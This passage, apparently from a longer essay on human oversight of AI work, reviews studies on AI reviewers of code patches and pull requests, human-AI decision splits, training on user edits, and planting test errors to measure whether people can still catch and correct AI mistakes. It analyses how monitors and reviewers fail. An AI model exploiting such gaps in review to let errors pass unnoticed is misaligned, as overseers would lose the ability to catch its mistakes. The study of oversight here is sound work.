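In the combined method, a reviewer's failure does more damage than the AI's. If the AI misses the only error in a case, the case may still get an ordinary search, but nobody looks at it again after a reviewer checks a flag and fails to correct the error.

The simulation leaves out the time corrections take. A reviewer who confirms an error returns the case to the original caseworker, who may already have a full queue. Chohlas-Wood assumed that correcting an error takes the same amount of work however someone found it. That is reasonable for comparing the methods, but it doesn't show whether caseworkers could keep up.

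The flags were also simulated, so a real AI's ability to flag errors is unknown. An AI that reads only the file can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Flags alone were enough for from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

Reviewers can also save time by letting the AI decide some cases alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

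In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate for every statement. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. When it was 50%, which gave no guidance, they were right 62% of the time. A second stage with new participants compared several arrangements.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
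| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, instead of people, improved accuracy. People had done worse than the AI on those cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Showing people the AI's estimate for the remaining cases made almost no further difference. The researchers estimate that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still give people some cases but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

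These results assume that all errors are equally harmful and that the AI's confidence is accurate. If the AI decides alone when it is 70% confident, about three in ten of those decisions will be wrong, and nobody will correct them. That may be acceptable for trivia, but an agency deciding on benefits should require higher confidence. It should also have people review a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone, since they would otherwise never see its confident mistakes.

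### AI reviewers and the work they create

An AI reviewer can read everything, but someone has to deal with its objections. Shen and colleagues had three Anthropic models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because those patches failed stricter tests.

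Across these nine settings, the AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the right ones. More effort generally helped. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, while the average cost per review rose from 4 cents to 12 cents.

Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when most patches are right. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. The next table applies the models' results to 1,000 such patches, 167 of them wrong. The few reviews without a usable verdict count as rejections.

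| AI reviewer | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, medium effort | 88 | 48 | 35% |
| Haiku, high effort | 82 | 95 | 54% |
| Haiku, medium effort | 61 | 167 | 73% |

If a person takes ten minutes to check each rejected patch, they spend about 15 minutes for every wrong patch Opus catches and 37 for every one Haiku catches at medium effort. Reading all 1,000 patches would take longer, at 60 minutes per wrong patch, even if the person missed none. But Opus would still miss 79 wrong patches. The false-alarm rates are also rough estimates, because the study had only 35 correct patches.

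In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer mentioned the defect that made it wrong. A person who saw only the verdict would miss that warning, but reading the comments on every accepted patch would use up much of the time saved. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the study no longer clearly shows that high effort is better than low.

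Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than expected because some errors are hard for both reviewers to see, as with Anna and Ben in the earlier example. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort each caught about half of the 55 wrong patches, but 21 got past both. If their mistakes had been independent, only about 13 would have.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that GitHub maintainers merged 45% of 281 pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers, compared with 68% of 1,176 with comments only from people. This doesn't show that AI review caused the lower rate, because maintainers may review the pull requests they already want and leave the rest to AI.

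Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that maintainers closed without merging, at most three in ten comments raised an important issue. But they didn't count unhelpful comments on the merged pull requests, which may have had just as many.

Developers act on many AI review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Project members marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. A resolved comment wasn't necessarily right, since developers can also mark a comment as resolved to dismiss it when they disagree.

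Developers were most likely to resolve comments that included a code change they could apply directly, and less likely to resolve long comments. This fits the idea that people correct more when correcting takes less work, although a ready-made change is also easy to accept without checking.

Rejecting a comment takes work too. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice. In 67, the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate. One developer replied that the check the AI said was missing was four lines above. At 30 seconds each, reading all 54,713 comments would have taken developers about 456 hours, before they changed any code. Much of this work falls on the people with the least time to spare. When a pull request's author resolved one of Copilot's comments, that author was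 one of the project's most active developers 78% of the time.

AI reviewers can test code by running it, but they can't test a research proposal that way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers who had discussed their disagreements. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The estimated agreement for another researcher was 77%. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

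An AI that only picked one of two proposals would therefore be a poor way to decide which ones researchers see. Training on human judgements may improve such filters. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with 6,749 scientists about AI-generated research ideas. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are.

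### Turning one correction into many

Fixing the same AI mistake by hand every day is wasteful. The clinician who corrected the Keppra dose in an AI-drafted note fixed only that note. An instruction to give doses in milligrams could prevent the error in later notes, and an automated test could catch any that still occur. Suppose the error appears 50 times a month and takes five minutes to fix by hand. If the test takes an hour to write and try out, and leads the AI to fix the error itself, it saves more than three hours in the first month. A bad instruction or test can also affect many notes, but people can find and delete it more easily than something a model has learned in training.

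A model can be trained on people's corrections without anyone first turning them into a rule. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to do this with records of users' edits to AI output. The simplest method trains the model to produce the edited version, and another trains it to prefer the edited version to the original. The paper assumes that users typically edit a response when it is unsatisfactory, and notes that the people who made the edits may want different things than later users do.

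Even a correct edit can be bad training data. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied records of 30,000 medical consultations with AI-drafted notes. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's source material didn't support. Some of these changes could still be right, since a doctor might add a laboratory result that the AI never received. But a model trained to reproduce that edit would learn to invent plausible results.

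The real notes were confidential, so the researchers tested training methods on hospital discharge summaries with simulated edits. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what doctors had written but also added unsupported content. When the researchers removed unsupported edits and edits that reflected personal style, the models kept much of the improvement and added far less unsupported content. Real edits might be harder to sort. Asking doctors to mark the reason for each change would help, but it would make correcting a note more work.

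Filtering edits doesn't remove errors that nobody edited. When a reviewer accepts a wrong output, it enters the training data as a good example. Suppose an AI makes 500 obvious errors and 500 subtle ones in 10,000 drafts, and reviewers fix 475 of the obvious errors and 125 of the subtle ones. If the next model learns from the finished drafts and reproduces their error rates, its first 10,000 drafts will have 25 obvious errors and 375 subtle ones.

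Equally careful reviewers would let through about 283 of these, fewer than before, although their undercorrection rate would rise from 40% to 71%. But if the cleaner drafts led them to stop looking for subtle errors, they would let through 376, only 6% fewer than before training. Rewarding a model for drafts that people leave unedited would carry a similar risk, because a draft with an unnoticed error would count as a success.

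The effort of correcting errors also affects this training data. In Beck's regression, having to type the right value raised the share of wrong figures that reviewers left uncorrected by about five percentage points. For every 1,000 wrong figures, about 50 more would enter the training data marked as correct. Before training on reviewed work, a company should have experts recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted and correct the errors they find.

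### Testing whether people can still correct the AI

Human oversight of a large AI system is meaningful if a person can find the errors that matter, change the outcome in time and bear the cost of doing so. An organisation can test all three together by planting serious errors throughout the AI's work, including the parts people don't normally see, with safeguards to prevent harm. It then tracks each error through to its final outcome. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

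| Stage | Errors remaining in the test, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The system shows the error to a person | 60 |
| The person recognises it | 45 |
| The person corrects or reports it | 36 |
| The change takes effect before the harm would occur | 27 |

Here people could prevent the harm from 27% of serious errors, even if the organisation can truthfully say that a person can override any decision. The largest loss came from the 40 errors that never reached anyone, so the first remedy is to change which cases people see. Better evidence might help people recognise the 15 errors they saw but missed. Nine reports came too late, so the organisation also needs a faster way to stop the AI or a delay before its decisions take effect.

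People recognised the other nine errors but left them alone, perhaps because correcting them took too long or would have caused trouble with a manager. To find out, the organisation could give some reviewers a one-click flag and promise them that flagging won't count against their targets. If they then report nearly every error they recognise, the time or trouble of correcting errors was probably the obstacle. The test should run during a busy week, since a reviewer who has 20 minutes for a repair on a quiet day may not have them when the queue is full.

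The organisation should decide beforehand how many errors it can accept getting past review, based on the harm an error would do. If more get through, it can hire more reviewers, restrict the AI to actions people can undo, or reduce the AI's output. The team with 3,000 minutes a week let through 64 errors when it received 1,000 drafts. If 64 is the most the organisation can accept, and neither the AI nor the review process improves, it should limit the AI to 1,000 drafts a week.
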